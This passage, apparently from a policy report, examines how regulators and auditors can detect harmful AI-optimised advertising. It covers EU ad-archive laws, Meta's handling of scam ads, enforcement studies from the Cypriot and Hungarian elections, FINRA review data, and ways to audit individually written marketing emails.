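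The software can discriminate even if nobody collects data on ethnicity, because it can use surnames, areas and purchases as proxies without anyone labelling them that way. If people are asked about their ethnicity, the optimiser must not have access to their answers, just as it must not have access to the message log, because it could use the answers to discriminate more effectively.

### Unequal groups and one person's weakness

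A campaign can treat every group equally and still prey on individuals. If 1% of a betting company's male customers and 1% of its female customers have a gambling problem, and an optimiser sends those people most of the free bets, men and women still receive equal shares. A campaign can also reach mainly one group without harming anyone, as when an ad for a hair product goes mostly to Black women. The same skew in an ad for a very expensive loan could do a lot of harm, and showing that ad equally to every group would spread the harm rather than prevent it.

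Group comparisons test whether people who should receive the same treatment do. To detect exploitation, an auditor has to find out whether the system treats a person differently because they are easier to hurt at that moment, and whether that treatment makes things worse for them. A matched-profile test that adds missed payments to one profile comes close to answering the first question, but it can detect exploitation only of the weaknesses that someone thought to add.

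The auditor can also check whether customers receive more offers than usual after a heavy loss. For every customer who lost more than £300 in a day, a program could compare the number of offers she received in the next 24 hours with the number she received during the same hours in weeks without such a loss. The days of the week need to match because people may both lose more and receive more offers on Fridays. If the number of offers regularly doubles after a heavy loss, the software is responding to the loss or to something closely linked to it.

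The company can test whether the offers do harm by withholding them from some customers at random. Marketing departments already do this to measure sales, as Wine Access did when it sent some customers no newsletter. Suppose 2,000 customers show possible signs of a gambling problem, and the company stops sending free bets to a random half of them for a month. If those who still receive offers deposit £410 on average and the others deposit £290, the offers caused about £120 of deposits per person. If the standard deviation of deposits were £800, the margin of error would be about £70. The company could then compare that £120 with the offers' effect on customers who don't show these signs.

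Such an experiment is not acceptable for people the company already believes are problem gamblers, because it would have to keep sending offers to half of them. It also measures only an average effect, so it could show that free bets increase the losses of customers like RTM, but not how much of his £46,000 he would have kept without the emails.

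## What do political ad archives show about public oversight?

An *ad archive* is a searchable public database of ads, with data on who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people saw it. Researchers, journalists and regulators can use one to examine a company's advertising without the company's help. Most experience with these archives so far comes from political ads. Archives have exposed a good deal, but the platforms that run them have closed them, reorganised them and cleaned up the results of searches that regulators were likely to make.

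### From a voluntary archive to EU law

During the 2016 US presidential election, Russian advertisers posed as American activists on Facebook, and some of them paid for their ads in roubles. In 2018, Facebook began requiring political advertisers to provide an identity document and a confirmed US address, and it opened a public database called the Ad Library. Google and other competitors soon opened their own, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. These archives were voluntary, so each company decided what to include and could change that decision later.

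Two EU laws have since made archives compulsory. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each of the largest platforms and search engines to keep an archive of ads of every kind (the text is in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires a *transparency notice* with every political ad. It also requires a single European repository where the public can search online political ads and their notices.

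| | DSA archives | TTPA repository |
|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | All ads on the largest platforms and search engines | Online political ads from any publisher |
| Payer | Advertiser, and whoever paid | Also whoever controls the advertiser |
| Money spent | Not required | Amount, and whether it came from public or private sources, inside or outside the EU |
| Targeting | Main criteria for including or excluding groups | Also the kinds of personal data used, the reasons for the criteria, and any use of AI |
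| Audience | Number of people reached, with totals by country for targeted groups | Number of people reached and, where feasible, views and reactions |
| Kept for | One year after the ad last ran | Seven years after the ad last ran |
| If the platform removes the ad | Content, advertiser and payer disappear, and the reasons for removal take their place | The notice stays |

Neither law requires a platform to publish the instructions behind an ad, the software's predictions about individual people, or what viewers did next. Article 39 also bars the archive from including personal data about recipients. A researcher could therefore learn that a free-bet ad reached 40,000 people in Ireland and that the company had aimed it at football fans, but not that the optimiser had shown it mostly to people with gambling problems.

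Article 39's rule on removed ads hampers auditors, because those ads are often the worst ones. Hiding a scam's text keeps the archive from spreading it, but also prevents anyone outside the platform from checking whether the same advertiser returned a week later with slightly different wording. Under the TTPA, at least the payer's name remains available.

Archives can hold even less outside the EU. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Meta's public library does not keep US commercial ads after they stop running. An auditor who wanted evidence of discounts in last month's ads would need copies made while the ads were running.

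### One ad with 150 versions

The running-shoe shop had 150 versions of its ad, built around ten headlines. Article 39 requires platforms to file the content of "the advertisement" but does not define when two versions count as separate ads. A platform that filed one typical version could argue that it had complied. If one of the ten headlines made a false health claim, a version chosen at random would have a one-in-ten chance of showing it.

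The European Commission took a stricter view of political ads in its draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025). Under the draft, copies of the same poster around a city can share a notice, but ads in one campaign that differ in look, content or medium each need their own. A party whose software wrote 40,000 different ads would therefore need 40,000 notices. Software could fill in the notices, and a researcher could sort them by computer because the law requires a machine-readable format.

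The notices would be of little use without the ads. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) sets the repository's data format, under which a publisher might identify an ad by its text, a transcript, links to the pictures or videos, or the publisher's own reference number. A researcher with only the number would depend on the publisher to keep the ad available. A corrected entry keeps its number and gets a new version tag, which lets an auditor see that the data changed but does not record variants of the ad.

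### Messages outside the archives

Article 39 and the DSA's limits on targeting do not apply to the emails a betting company sends from its own database. The archives also omit the company's text messages and the replies of a shop's chatbot.

The TTPA covers political messages in any medium, but its notice requirement applies to advertising services that someone normally pays for. According to the Commission's draft guidance, a candidate who writes and posts her own social media messages does not need a notice. The same reasoning seems to exempt a party that emails supporters using its own staff and software.

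The regulation's limits on targeting apply even when a party does the work itself. A party newsletter is exempt only if the party uses only subscription data and does not use personal data to select recipients or the messages they get. A party that let a generator tailor each email would lose this exemption. It would have to get each recipient's explicit consent, keep a record of how the targeting worked, and publish a risk assessment every year. An auditor could learn something from those documents, but the public still could not search the emails.

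### Enforcement since December 2025

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X ran an ad archive that was unreliable and not transparent enough, deceived users with its paid blue checkmarks, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access.

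The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier. Article 39 requires platforms to keep an ad for only one year after it last runs, so X could lawfully have deleted every archived ad that stopped running in the investigation's first year.

On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok, which it had been investigating since February 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok promised to publish the full content of each ad as it appears in users' feeds, including the web addresses it links to, and to update the archive within 24 hours. It also promised to publish advertisers' targeting criteria and totals by sex, age group and country, and to improve the search tools. If Meta also committed to publishing ads as they appear in feeds, a shop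 could look up what Meta's software had done to its ads.

TikTok had between two and twelve months to carry out its promises, depending on the measure. Liberties, a European civil-liberties organisation, tested the archive in early 2026 for *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Searches for Hungary's two leading politicians returned nothing, and a search for Fidesz, then the governing party, returned 29 ads. TikTok bans political ads, which may explain the low numbers. But results also vanished during scrolling, and narrowing the date range sometimes hid the newest ads. Some of TikTok's deadlines had not yet passed, so the test does not prove that it broke its promises.

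The TTPA is further from working. The Commission launched a pilot of the European repository on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect, and its use is voluntary for publishers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* gives no start date for the full version. In January, Liberties warned in *Feedback on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation on the European repository* (2026) that the rules set no time limit. It also objected that the Commission's expert group appeared to consist entirely of political advertising service providers.

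National enforcement is uneven too. Three months before Hungary's April 2026 election, the justice ministry said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it had no data on an enforcement authority or penalties. Liberties concluded that Hungary had neither and so could not punish breaches.

The European Commission's own *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the DSA has so far not made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. On 4 November the Commission asked researchers, journalists and companies for evidence to help it write technical guidelines for DSA archives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

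### Google and Meta leave the market

Google and Meta both stopped accepting political ads in the EU shortly before the TTPA took full effect. Google stopped on 22 September 2025 and closed its archive of political ads. *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (AlgoSoc, 2025), by a researcher who had tracked such ads for five years, reports that the closure deleted seven years of European political advertising history. According to Liberties, Google also moved 60% to 70% of the ads it had labelled political into other categories.

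Google's general archive remains open, but it has no keyword search, and Google completely removes any ad it has terminated. An auditor must therefore already suspect a particular advertiser and copy its ads while they are running.

Meta merged its political archive into its general one, which left researchers with less data and made searching harder. But anyone who clicks past a warning can still see ads that broke Meta's rules. This is much better for an auditor than hiding them, and it is one reason Liberties could report in detail on Meta and hardly at all on Google.

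Hungarian politicians kept buying Facebook ads despite a ban on political ads, and Meta did not classify many of these ads as political. Ads without that classification have no spending or targeting data. If a platform enforces a ban poorly, the public can therefore end up knowing less about political ads than when the ads were allowed.

Liberties argues that a platform that shows a political ad and earns money from it is a publisher under the TTPA, even if the platform's own rules forbid the ad. It wants platforms to collect the missing information and file it in the European repository. I find this persuasive because otherwise a company could escape the law by announcing a ban and enforcing it badly. The Commission would still need to explain what a platform should do when the advertiser has disappeared and nobody can supply the information.

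The TTPA would make it unlawful for a large platform to delete its political ads after a few years, as Google did. But it lets large platforms keep the ads in their own archives and provide access through the European repository. It would be safer if the Commission also kept a copy, because fining a platform for deleting its archive would not restore the ads.

### What advertisers declare about themselves

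An archive's accuracy also depends on what advertisers declare. Gazette.ie's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation* reports that the Commission describes the TTPA as a system of "truthful self-declaration". The buyer states whether an ad is political and who is paying. The publisher must have obvious errors corrected, but may not detect a plausible lie.

Many early declarations were incomplete. AlgoSoc's researcher examined 65 campaigns from the Dutch election of October 2025, which advertisers had declared on a portal run by media industry associations. Only 43 named the media channels they used. The three largest campaigns that omitted this information together cost more than €3.2 million, including €2.4 million spent by the party D66. Most declarations also omitted the texts and pictures, the data sources and the targeting criteria. The law had been in full effect for only a few weeks,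 so later declarations may be more complete.

Labels for AI-made content also depend on the advertiser. In September 2026 Resemble AI searched Meta's Ad Library for 509 companies and ran 37,768 pictures and videos through its detection software. Rijo reports that the software flagged 3,379 of them, or 8.9%, as made or altered by AI. The ad text mentioned AI in only two cases. Resemble AI also checked 971 files for *provenance metadata*, hidden data that records how a file was made, and found none.

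Resemble AI sells the detection software it used, and its report ends with an advertisement for it. The company calls every rate "a floor" because it did not check the sound in most of the ads. In a separate set from nine betting, prediction-market and cryptocurrency brands, 62 of the 142 fakes were detected only through their audio. But false alarms would make the reported rates too high. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine files, about 350 of the 3,379 flagged files would be mistakes, and at 5% more than half would be.

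Not every flagged ad needed a label either. New York's law, in force since June 2026, covers synthetic performers, and fewer than half of the fakes showed a person. The count would also miss any label Meta displayed outside the ad's text. Still, even if only a tenth of the flags were correct, two mentions among some 340 ads would be very few.

An archive can help expose missing labels. From December 2025, a Hungarian Facebook page called "Not Our War" promoted only AI-generated videos about war. It placed 129 ads without disclosing the use of AI or labelling them political. Monitors could still see that it had narrowed its targeting to five municipalities in the constituency where the justice minister was standing.

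### The searches that Meta prepared for

In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the Ad Library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched most often to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram. Their stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

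Within months the searches found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator told a news outlet that fraudulent ads were declining. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe, and compiled keyword lists for each country.

Meta also changed the ad library. Searches now show only active ads unless the user chooses otherwise, and when a new search returns ads, Meta's systems check each one against its rules again. Managers considered abolishing keyword search but feared regulators' reaction. Meta says it is not considering this now.

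Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said removing scam ads was not misleading, because the company removed them from its platforms as well as from its ad library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Every deletion protects someone, as Stone says, but his argument about the library works only if the searches are representative. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the searches will return nothing while the other 9,500 keep running. The fall in users' reports is better evidence of progress, though Pinterest's researchers found that reports tracked prevalence only weakly on their service.

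Regulators made this easy by treating a few predictable searches as a sample. They could instead require a complete list of ads and sample it at random, or at least change their keywords and keep them secret. Because a search can trigger deletions, an investigator should save the results of the first search.

### An archive for individually written messages

No law requires a public archive of the betting company's 10 million emails, and publishing all of them would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues showed that a person's ads can reveal their politics and employment. A hundred free-bet emails to one customer, even without her name, could reveal when she gambles and how much she loses to anyone who recognised a single detail. A workable archive would publish part of the record and reserve the rest for a regulator or approved researchers:

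| | Anyone can see | Only approved auditors can see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Dates of use, number of messages and a digital fingerprint | Full text |
| Messages | A random sample without personal details, and the most-sent variants | The complete log, with codes for names |
| Audience | Totals for large groups | Individual customers' histories |
| Optimiser | Its goal and limits | Its predictions about each customer |

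A *digital fingerprint* is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing one word produces a different code, so a company that published the fingerprint of instruction set 17 in March could not pass off a more innocent version as the original when an auditor asked for it in September. The company could keep the wording secret in the meantime.

The sample should include emails from every instruction set. Ten emails from each of 400 sets would make 4,000. If a faulty instruction spoiled half the emails written from it, all ten would look acceptable less than one time in a thousand, but if it spoiled one in 50, all ten would look acceptable about four times out of five. The archive also has to publish how many emails came from each set, because researchers need those counts to estimate the overall rate of spoiled emails.

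Removing personal details takes some care. Instead of blacking out the sentence "You lost £412 on Tuesday", the company could change it to "You lost [£300–£500] [two days before]", so that a reader could still see that the offer followed a heavy loss.

The most useful figure about the audience might be the share of free bets that went to the 2% of customers with the heaviest losses. Totals for small groups are riskier because they can reveal information about individuals. If the archive showed 100 recipients aged over 80 in one town on Monday and 101 on Tuesday, a neighbour who knew that one man of that age had just opened an account could guess that he was receiving free bets. The company can prevent this by combining small groups, publishing less often and adding a little random noise, as Meta did with its estimates of race.

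Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the emails than the instructions, because any customer can forward an email to a competitor. The TTPA already balances some of these interests for political ads. Approved researchers, journalists and certain other groups can request information, and the company has a month to respond. It may give amounts of money as ranges to protect its commercial interests, but the law offers no such option for targeting criteria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) dismissed Amazon's request to annul its duty to publish an ad archive under Article 39. A betting company might reasonably ask for a six-month delay before even approved researchers see its instructions, provided the regulator can see them at once.

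The public also needs a way to check that the archive is complete. Each email could carry a random reference number, and the archive could list all 10 million numbers without saying who received them. A customer could look up any email she had kept. If the company had left out 1% of its emails at random, checking 300 donated emails would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing email. If it had left out only emails to the customers who lost the most, the check would work only if some of those customers donated their emails.

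## Does review after sending catch harmful messages in time?

Review after sending catches some harmful messages, but often after many people have seen them. If a betting company finds a misleading free-bet email halfway through a campaign, it can stop sending the email, refund customers who lost money because of it, and discipline whoever caused the mistake. Stopping the email helps less the later it happens, and by the last day of the campaign it doesn't help at all. Refunds can still correct the harm months later if the company knows who received the email. A penalty may deter the next offender even if it comes too late to help any customer in this case.

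### Facebook's political ads in 2020

In 2020 Facebook required advertisers in many countries to declare their political ads and name whoever had paid. It checked undeclared ads before they ran and could still take them down afterwards. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, measured how well enforcement worked after ads ran. Each day from July 2020 to February 2021, their software copied the active ads of advertisers that had recently run a political ad. It collected 33.8 million ads and rechecked each one 14 days after it first appeared.

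Within those 14 days, Facebook took down 72,678 ads as undeclared political advertising. Three of the researchers judged a random sample of 300 of these ads from the United States. They considered 55% not political and 22% political, and could not agree on the other 23%. If the disputed ads are counted as political, about 45% of the takedowns were correct, which would be some 32,500 worldwide.

To find ads that Facebook had missed, the researchers looked at candidates, parties and similar advertisers, which had to declare all their ads. Facebook failed to detect 116,963 undeclared ads from these advertisers. It therefore caught about 22% of undeclared political ads, or 32,500 ÷ (32,500 + 117,000). The true share is probably lower, because the researchers did not count missed ads from other kinds of advertisers.

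Facebook took down 40% of the ads it detected as political within a day, and the median time to removal was under two days. But half of all political ads ran for less than three days. The detected ads had collected between 2.1 and 2.4 billion impressions, about 30,000 each, before Facebook removed them. Facebook probably recognised another 49,263 ads as political only after they had finished running.

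The results also varied by country. In the United States, 0.85% of the ads from self-described political advertisers ran undeclared and undetected, compared with 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. An advertiser or regulator that tests a review system in one language can't assume it works as well in another.

The study describes software that is now six years old, and an undeclared ad is not necessarily harmful. The study also leaves out ads that Facebook blocked before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the United States in the months before the 2020 election, though that total may count the same ad more than once if the advertiser resubmitted it.

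### Cyprus in 2026

Meta, Google and TikTok had all banned political ads in the EU by the Cypriot parliamentary election of 24 May 2026, so any political ad they ran there broke their own rules. Two academics working with MedDMO, a research group that monitors online media in the Mediterranean, searched the companies' ad archives, starting from October 2025, for ads that named any of the 753 candidates or their parties.

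*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that researchers found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta's platforms, many of them bought through candidates' official accounts. Meta removed fewer than 1% of the ads while they were running. The researchers then met Meta through an EU scheme that puts election monitors in touch with platforms. Within 30 hours, 687 takedown notices appeared, compared with a previous single-day record of four.

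Researchers found 887 political ads on TikTok from 67 advertisers, representing all 15 registered parties. TikTok removed one ad in the first 220 days, then 631 within five days of a meeting with the researchers. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* likewise concludes that direct contact brought much faster action than ordinary reporting channels.

The sudden removals are strong evidence that both companies could have acted earlier. The project took two people about a month each, which is very little work for a platform. But the removals may have protected few voters. If the 1% figure for Meta includes the days after the meeting, nearly all of the 687 notices must have been for ads that had already stopped running.

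On Google, the researchers found one offending advertiser, with 15 ads that Google had filed under headings such as "Arts & Entertainment". They believe Google's identity checks kept most political advertisers out. That is a reasonable explanation, but candidates may also have preferred Facebook, or gaps in Google's archive may have hidden other offenders.

MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* could find only ads that were in the archives and named a candidate or party. It still describes five campaigns whose sponsors had hidden their identity, with more than 450 ads between them. Some replaced their accounts after a platform had acted against them, and one published invented opinion polls in the last days before the vote. Taking those polls down a week later would have been too late for the people who had already voted.

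### Hungary in 2026

Monitors of Hungary's April election appeared to get better results from Meta. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) reports that one research institute flagged 1,739 items to Meta, which removed 73% of them, usually within a day. On election day, removals took one or two hours. Meta removed 61% of the flagged ads.

These figures do not contradict the 1% from Cyprus. The Hungarian rate is the share of reported items that Meta removed at any time, whereas the Cypriot rate is the share of all ads identified by the researchers that Meta removed while the ads were running. A platform can respond well to reports from people it knows and still find very little on its own.

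Google removed none of the 15 ads that the institute reported and sent no written reply. The ads promoted a government petition and were nearly identical to ads that Meta had taken down. Verifying who had bought the ads could not have solved this problem, because the dispute was about whether they were political.

The Hungarian study includes four anonymous Facebook pages that ran 662 ads with AI-generated videos, all aimed at a constituency of about 76,000 voters. One page, "Dog Adventures", promoted five videos through 121 ads. In 111 of 116 cases, the page had another ad for the same video running by the day after an ad ended. It had at least one ad running on each of its 50 days, and ran up to 17 ads for one video at the same time. Meta labelled all 121 ads as political and repeatedly stopped individual ads, but the page kept advertising.

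Other cases suggest that Meta did not link identical videos. On 6 February the page "Not Our War" launched ten ads with the same video. Meta removed five within four days for violent content, and the other five ran until 23 February. The operators then cut the video from 38 to 27 seconds and replaced the opening scene, a helicopter being shot down, with an ultrasound examination. When Meta began removing the ads for being political, which no edit could change, the operators went back to the longer video.

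By 28 February, Meta had removed ten ads for another of the page's videos. The same day, the video reappeared on a day-old page, where a single ad ran for more than three weeks and reached 76,831 accounts. Liberties also found that Meta removed many Hungarian ads without acting against the pages or accounts behind them.

Meta's archive often doesn't show whether the company removed an ad or the advertiser's booking ran out, so some of the relaunches may not have followed a removal. The reach figures count accounts rather than voters. The researchers also chose these pages because they looked suspicious, so the sample can't be used to calculate a general failure rate. The pages are still good evidence of how an advertiser gets round a review that treats each ad as a separate case. People apparently needed some days to re-edit that video, but a generator could produce a new edit after every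 removal.

### Meta's scam ads

Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters are a better guide to commercial harm than political ads are. The articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describe them. In December 2024 Meta estimated that it showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta also projected that scams and banned goods would account for about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

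Meta's software had flagged many of these advertisers, but the company banned an advertiser only if the software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspects more to advertise. Suppose the software correctly estimates an 80% chance of fraud for each of 1,000 advertisers. Banning them all would stop about 800 frauds and shut out about 200 honest businesses, while the 95% rule would let all 1,000 stay. Some caution is fair to honest advertisers, but instead of banning suspects, a company could hold their ads until someone had checked them.

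Human review slows down enforcement if a flagged ad keeps running in the meantime. When Meta's software flagged an ad bought through one of its large Chinese agency partners, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. According to a Meta document, the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

Users' reports did not make up for this. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. These reports concerned messages between accounts, not ads, so the 96% does not measure how Meta handled complaints about advertising.

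Stone, Meta's spokesperson, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. The number of removals doesn't show how many people saw the ads first, and people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. Counts from Meta's archive can't settle the question either, because Meta's staff had removed scam ads from the results of searches that regulators used.

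Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters journalists, tested the system by placing ads that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. He placed them through agencies that openly accepted banned ads. Meta's review began approving the ads within 20 minutes, and they reached more than 20,000 users in a week. Meta's software also offered him ten new variants, including one that promised a "proven system", and suggested that he approve them all, but he declined. A single test on a budget of about $300 cannot show how often such ads get through, but in this case review before launch failed and later review did not make up for it.

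### Checking the advertiser

Verification means that a platform confirms who an advertiser is before it accepts any ads. This is attractive for AI-run campaigns because the platform has only one advertiser to check, even if that advertiser generates 40,000 variants. Verification would also make it harder for a banned advertiser to return the next day under another name, as the Hungarian and Cypriot campaigns did.

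Taiwan and Singapore have both required verification. Taiwan's regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Meta complied after calculating that the fines would exceed its entire profit there. According to Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in the two markets by up to 29%.

But Meta's system then showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries. One of its documents noted that the harm would move to those countries along with the revenue. A regulator that measured scams only in Taiwan would therefore overestimate the worldwide benefit.

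Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. These figures cover only two kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for citizens' reports. The 29% is the better estimate of verification's initial effect, but neither it nor the ministry's figures isolate the effect over a longer period.

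Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it would lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by turning advertisers away. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures. He is right about the limits, because the betting company in the free-bet example would pass any identity check, and its optimiser could still send most of the offers to people with a gambling problem.

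The European Commission may nevertheless push Meta towards advertiser verification, which is one of the remedies it suggests. On 3 December 2026, it announced that Meta had probably failed to protect its users from scam ads, which had collected billions of impressions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding carries no immediate fine (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026), and Meta "firmly" rejected it (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026). The Commission had opened its investigation in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier.

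### Faults in messages that a person approved

Human readers also let faulty messages through, so the lack of one may not fully explain these failures. FINRA has some of the best figures. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that broker-dealers had filed after first use, and found 10% of them non-compliant. If firms followed the rule requiring a principal's approval before filing, principals approved about 17,000 communications that broke the standards.

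The filings are not a random sample of financial marketing. Firms must file some kinds of communication, such as those that promote particular investment funds, and may choose to file others. The 593 firms in the data filed an average of 299 communications each, but the median was eight, so a few large firms filed most of them. "Non-compliant" can also cover anything from a missing disclosure to a serious falsehood.

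The 10% also doesn't measure how well principals find faults, because nobody counted the faults they corrected. Suppose 400 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the principal corrects 300 of them. The remaining 100 make up 10% of the filings, and the principal has caught 75% of the faulty drafts. If 110 drafts are faulty and the principal corrects ten, 10% of the filings are still faulty, but the principal has caught about 9% of the faulty drafts.

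FINRA's staff also reviewed 4,501 communications that firms filed *before* first use, and found 24% of them non-compliant, compared with 10% of those filed after use. A principal should have approved both sets, and FINRA's staff judged both. The sets differ mainly in who filed them and why. New firms must file widely distributed communications in advance during their first year, and 889 of their 1,295 filings (69%) were non-compliant. Without those filings, the 24% rate falls to about 6%, so it isn't evidence that review before use works worse.

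That doesn't prove that review before use works better either, because the remaining filings also differ from those made after use. To compare the two methods fairly, FINRA would have to assign similar communications to each at random and count how many customers saw each fault. The advantage of reviewing first is that firms can hold back a faulty communication. Firms had to withhold their fund comparisons until they had made any changes FINRA required, and 176 of these comparisons were non-compliant.

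### How many people a campaign reaches before the review ends

Suppose a broker-dealer emails a misleading fund advertisement to 5,000 customers a day for five business days. The firm must file the advertisement with FINRA within ten business days of first use. FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review such filings in 2025, down from 38 in 2023. At the 2025 average, if the firm files on the last permitted day, the review ends on about the 25th business day, at least four weeks after all 25,000 customers received the email. If the firm files on the first day, the review ends on about day 15, still two weeks after the last email.

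This kind of review was never meant to stop a harmful campaign quickly, and the firm's own checks could be much faster. How much harm those checks would prevent depends on how the campaign grows. The table compares the steady campaign with one in which an optimiser sends 800 emails on the first day and doubles the number each day because the misleading version sells.

| Firm stops the email at the end of | Steady campaign, already sent | Doubling campaign, already sent |
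|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5,000 (20%) | 800 (3%) |
| Day 2 | 10,000 (40%) | 2,400 (10%) |
| Day 3 | 15,000 (60%) | 5,600 (23%) |
| Day 5 or later | 25,000 (100%) | 24,800 (100%) |

A check on the second evening would prevent 60% of the harm in the steady campaign and 90% in the doubling one. But a fault is hardest to find while it is small. If the firm sends 100,000 emails a day in total, the misleading version makes up only 0.8% of the first day's emails, and a random sample of 100 would miss it 45% of the time. A sample of that size on the fifth day would almost certainly include it, but by then all the misleading emails would have been sent. The firm therefore has to read more emails in the first days of a campaign than later, and give priority to the variants that are growing fastest.

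### Correcting the harm

Taking down an ad doesn't help people who have already acted on it, and scam victims often have nobody to pay them back. In a Canadian case that Reuters described, fraudsters took over a military recruiter's Facebook account and used it to sell a cryptocurrency scheme to her colleagues. Police helped trace C$65,000 to Nigeria, but an investigator thought the money would be difficult or impossible to recover.

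A business that can be found and has kept proper records can more easily repair the harm from a message it has already sent. If 500 of the 25,000 customers bought the fund after the misleading email, the broker-dealer can send a correction to everyone and offer to reverse those 500 purchases. This works even if the review took five weeks, though less well if the price has fallen or a customer has already spent the money. The firm also needs to know who received which version. Removal rates like those from Cyprus and Hungary don't measure this kind of repair.

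### Deterring the next offender

Takedowns alone have deterred few persistent offenders. Le Pochat and colleagues followed the 75 advertisers that had the most ads taken down. All 75 kept advertising. Only 22 declared a larger share of their political ads afterwards, and 12 of those did not sustain the improvement. When Facebook temporarily banned political ads after the 2020 US election, 1,018 advertisers that had previously declared all their ads as political ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Carolan reports that one candidate in Cyprus kept running ads after 19 violations.

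Meta's penalties were often too weak to deter advertisers. According to documents in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some large accounts could be flagged more than 500 times without losing access. Voltsichina and colleagues describe Meta's removals in Hungary as a running cost that did not stop the operators.

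Stricter enforcement worked while it lasted. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary. Other things also changed in those months, including Meta's rules for admitting new agencies, so the team's work and its disbanding may not fully explain the fall and later rise.

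Platforms respond to incentives too. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest of them. According to a November 2024 document, its leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. In Taiwan, where the threatened fines exceeded the profit, Meta acted quickly. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or almost $10 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. The threat of a fine deters a company only if it expects to pay, and the Commission has not yet imposed any fine in this case.

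A licensed betting company should be easier to deter than an anonymous scammer, because it can be identified and has a licence and assets to lose. But a penalty does not change how the company's AI optimiser behaves unless someone at the company changes the optimiser's goal or limits.

### Messages written for one person

Most of this evidence concerns ads that showed many people the same content. The Hungarian pages come closest to an AI-run campaign because software made their videos. But the operators reused each video many times, and one ad could reach more than 100,000 accounts.

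Individually written messages are harder to review than ads shown to many people. Suppose one in 1,000 people who receive a misleading offer reports it. If 30,000 people see the same ad, the platform gets about 30 reports about one text and can remove it for everyone. If 30,000 customers each get a differently worded email with the same false promise, the company also gets about 30 reports, each about a different text. If staff treat each report as a separate case, as Meta seems to have done in Hungary, they will confirm 30 faults in emails that customers have already read but prevent no new ones. They can stop further misleading emails if they trace the reports to the instructions the AI used to write them all.

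A company can measure how quickly it stops faulty instruction sets by using its message log to work out what share of each set's planned emails had gone out before someone stopped it. If an instruction set was due to write 25,000 emails and the company halted it after 4,000, the review prevented 84% of them. This calculation leaves out faults nobody found, so the company should also run drills. A manager could add a harmless error, such as a misspelt product code, to one instruction set without telling the reviewers, and time how long they take to stop it. They would probably take longer to notice a correctly worded offer that goes to the wrong people.
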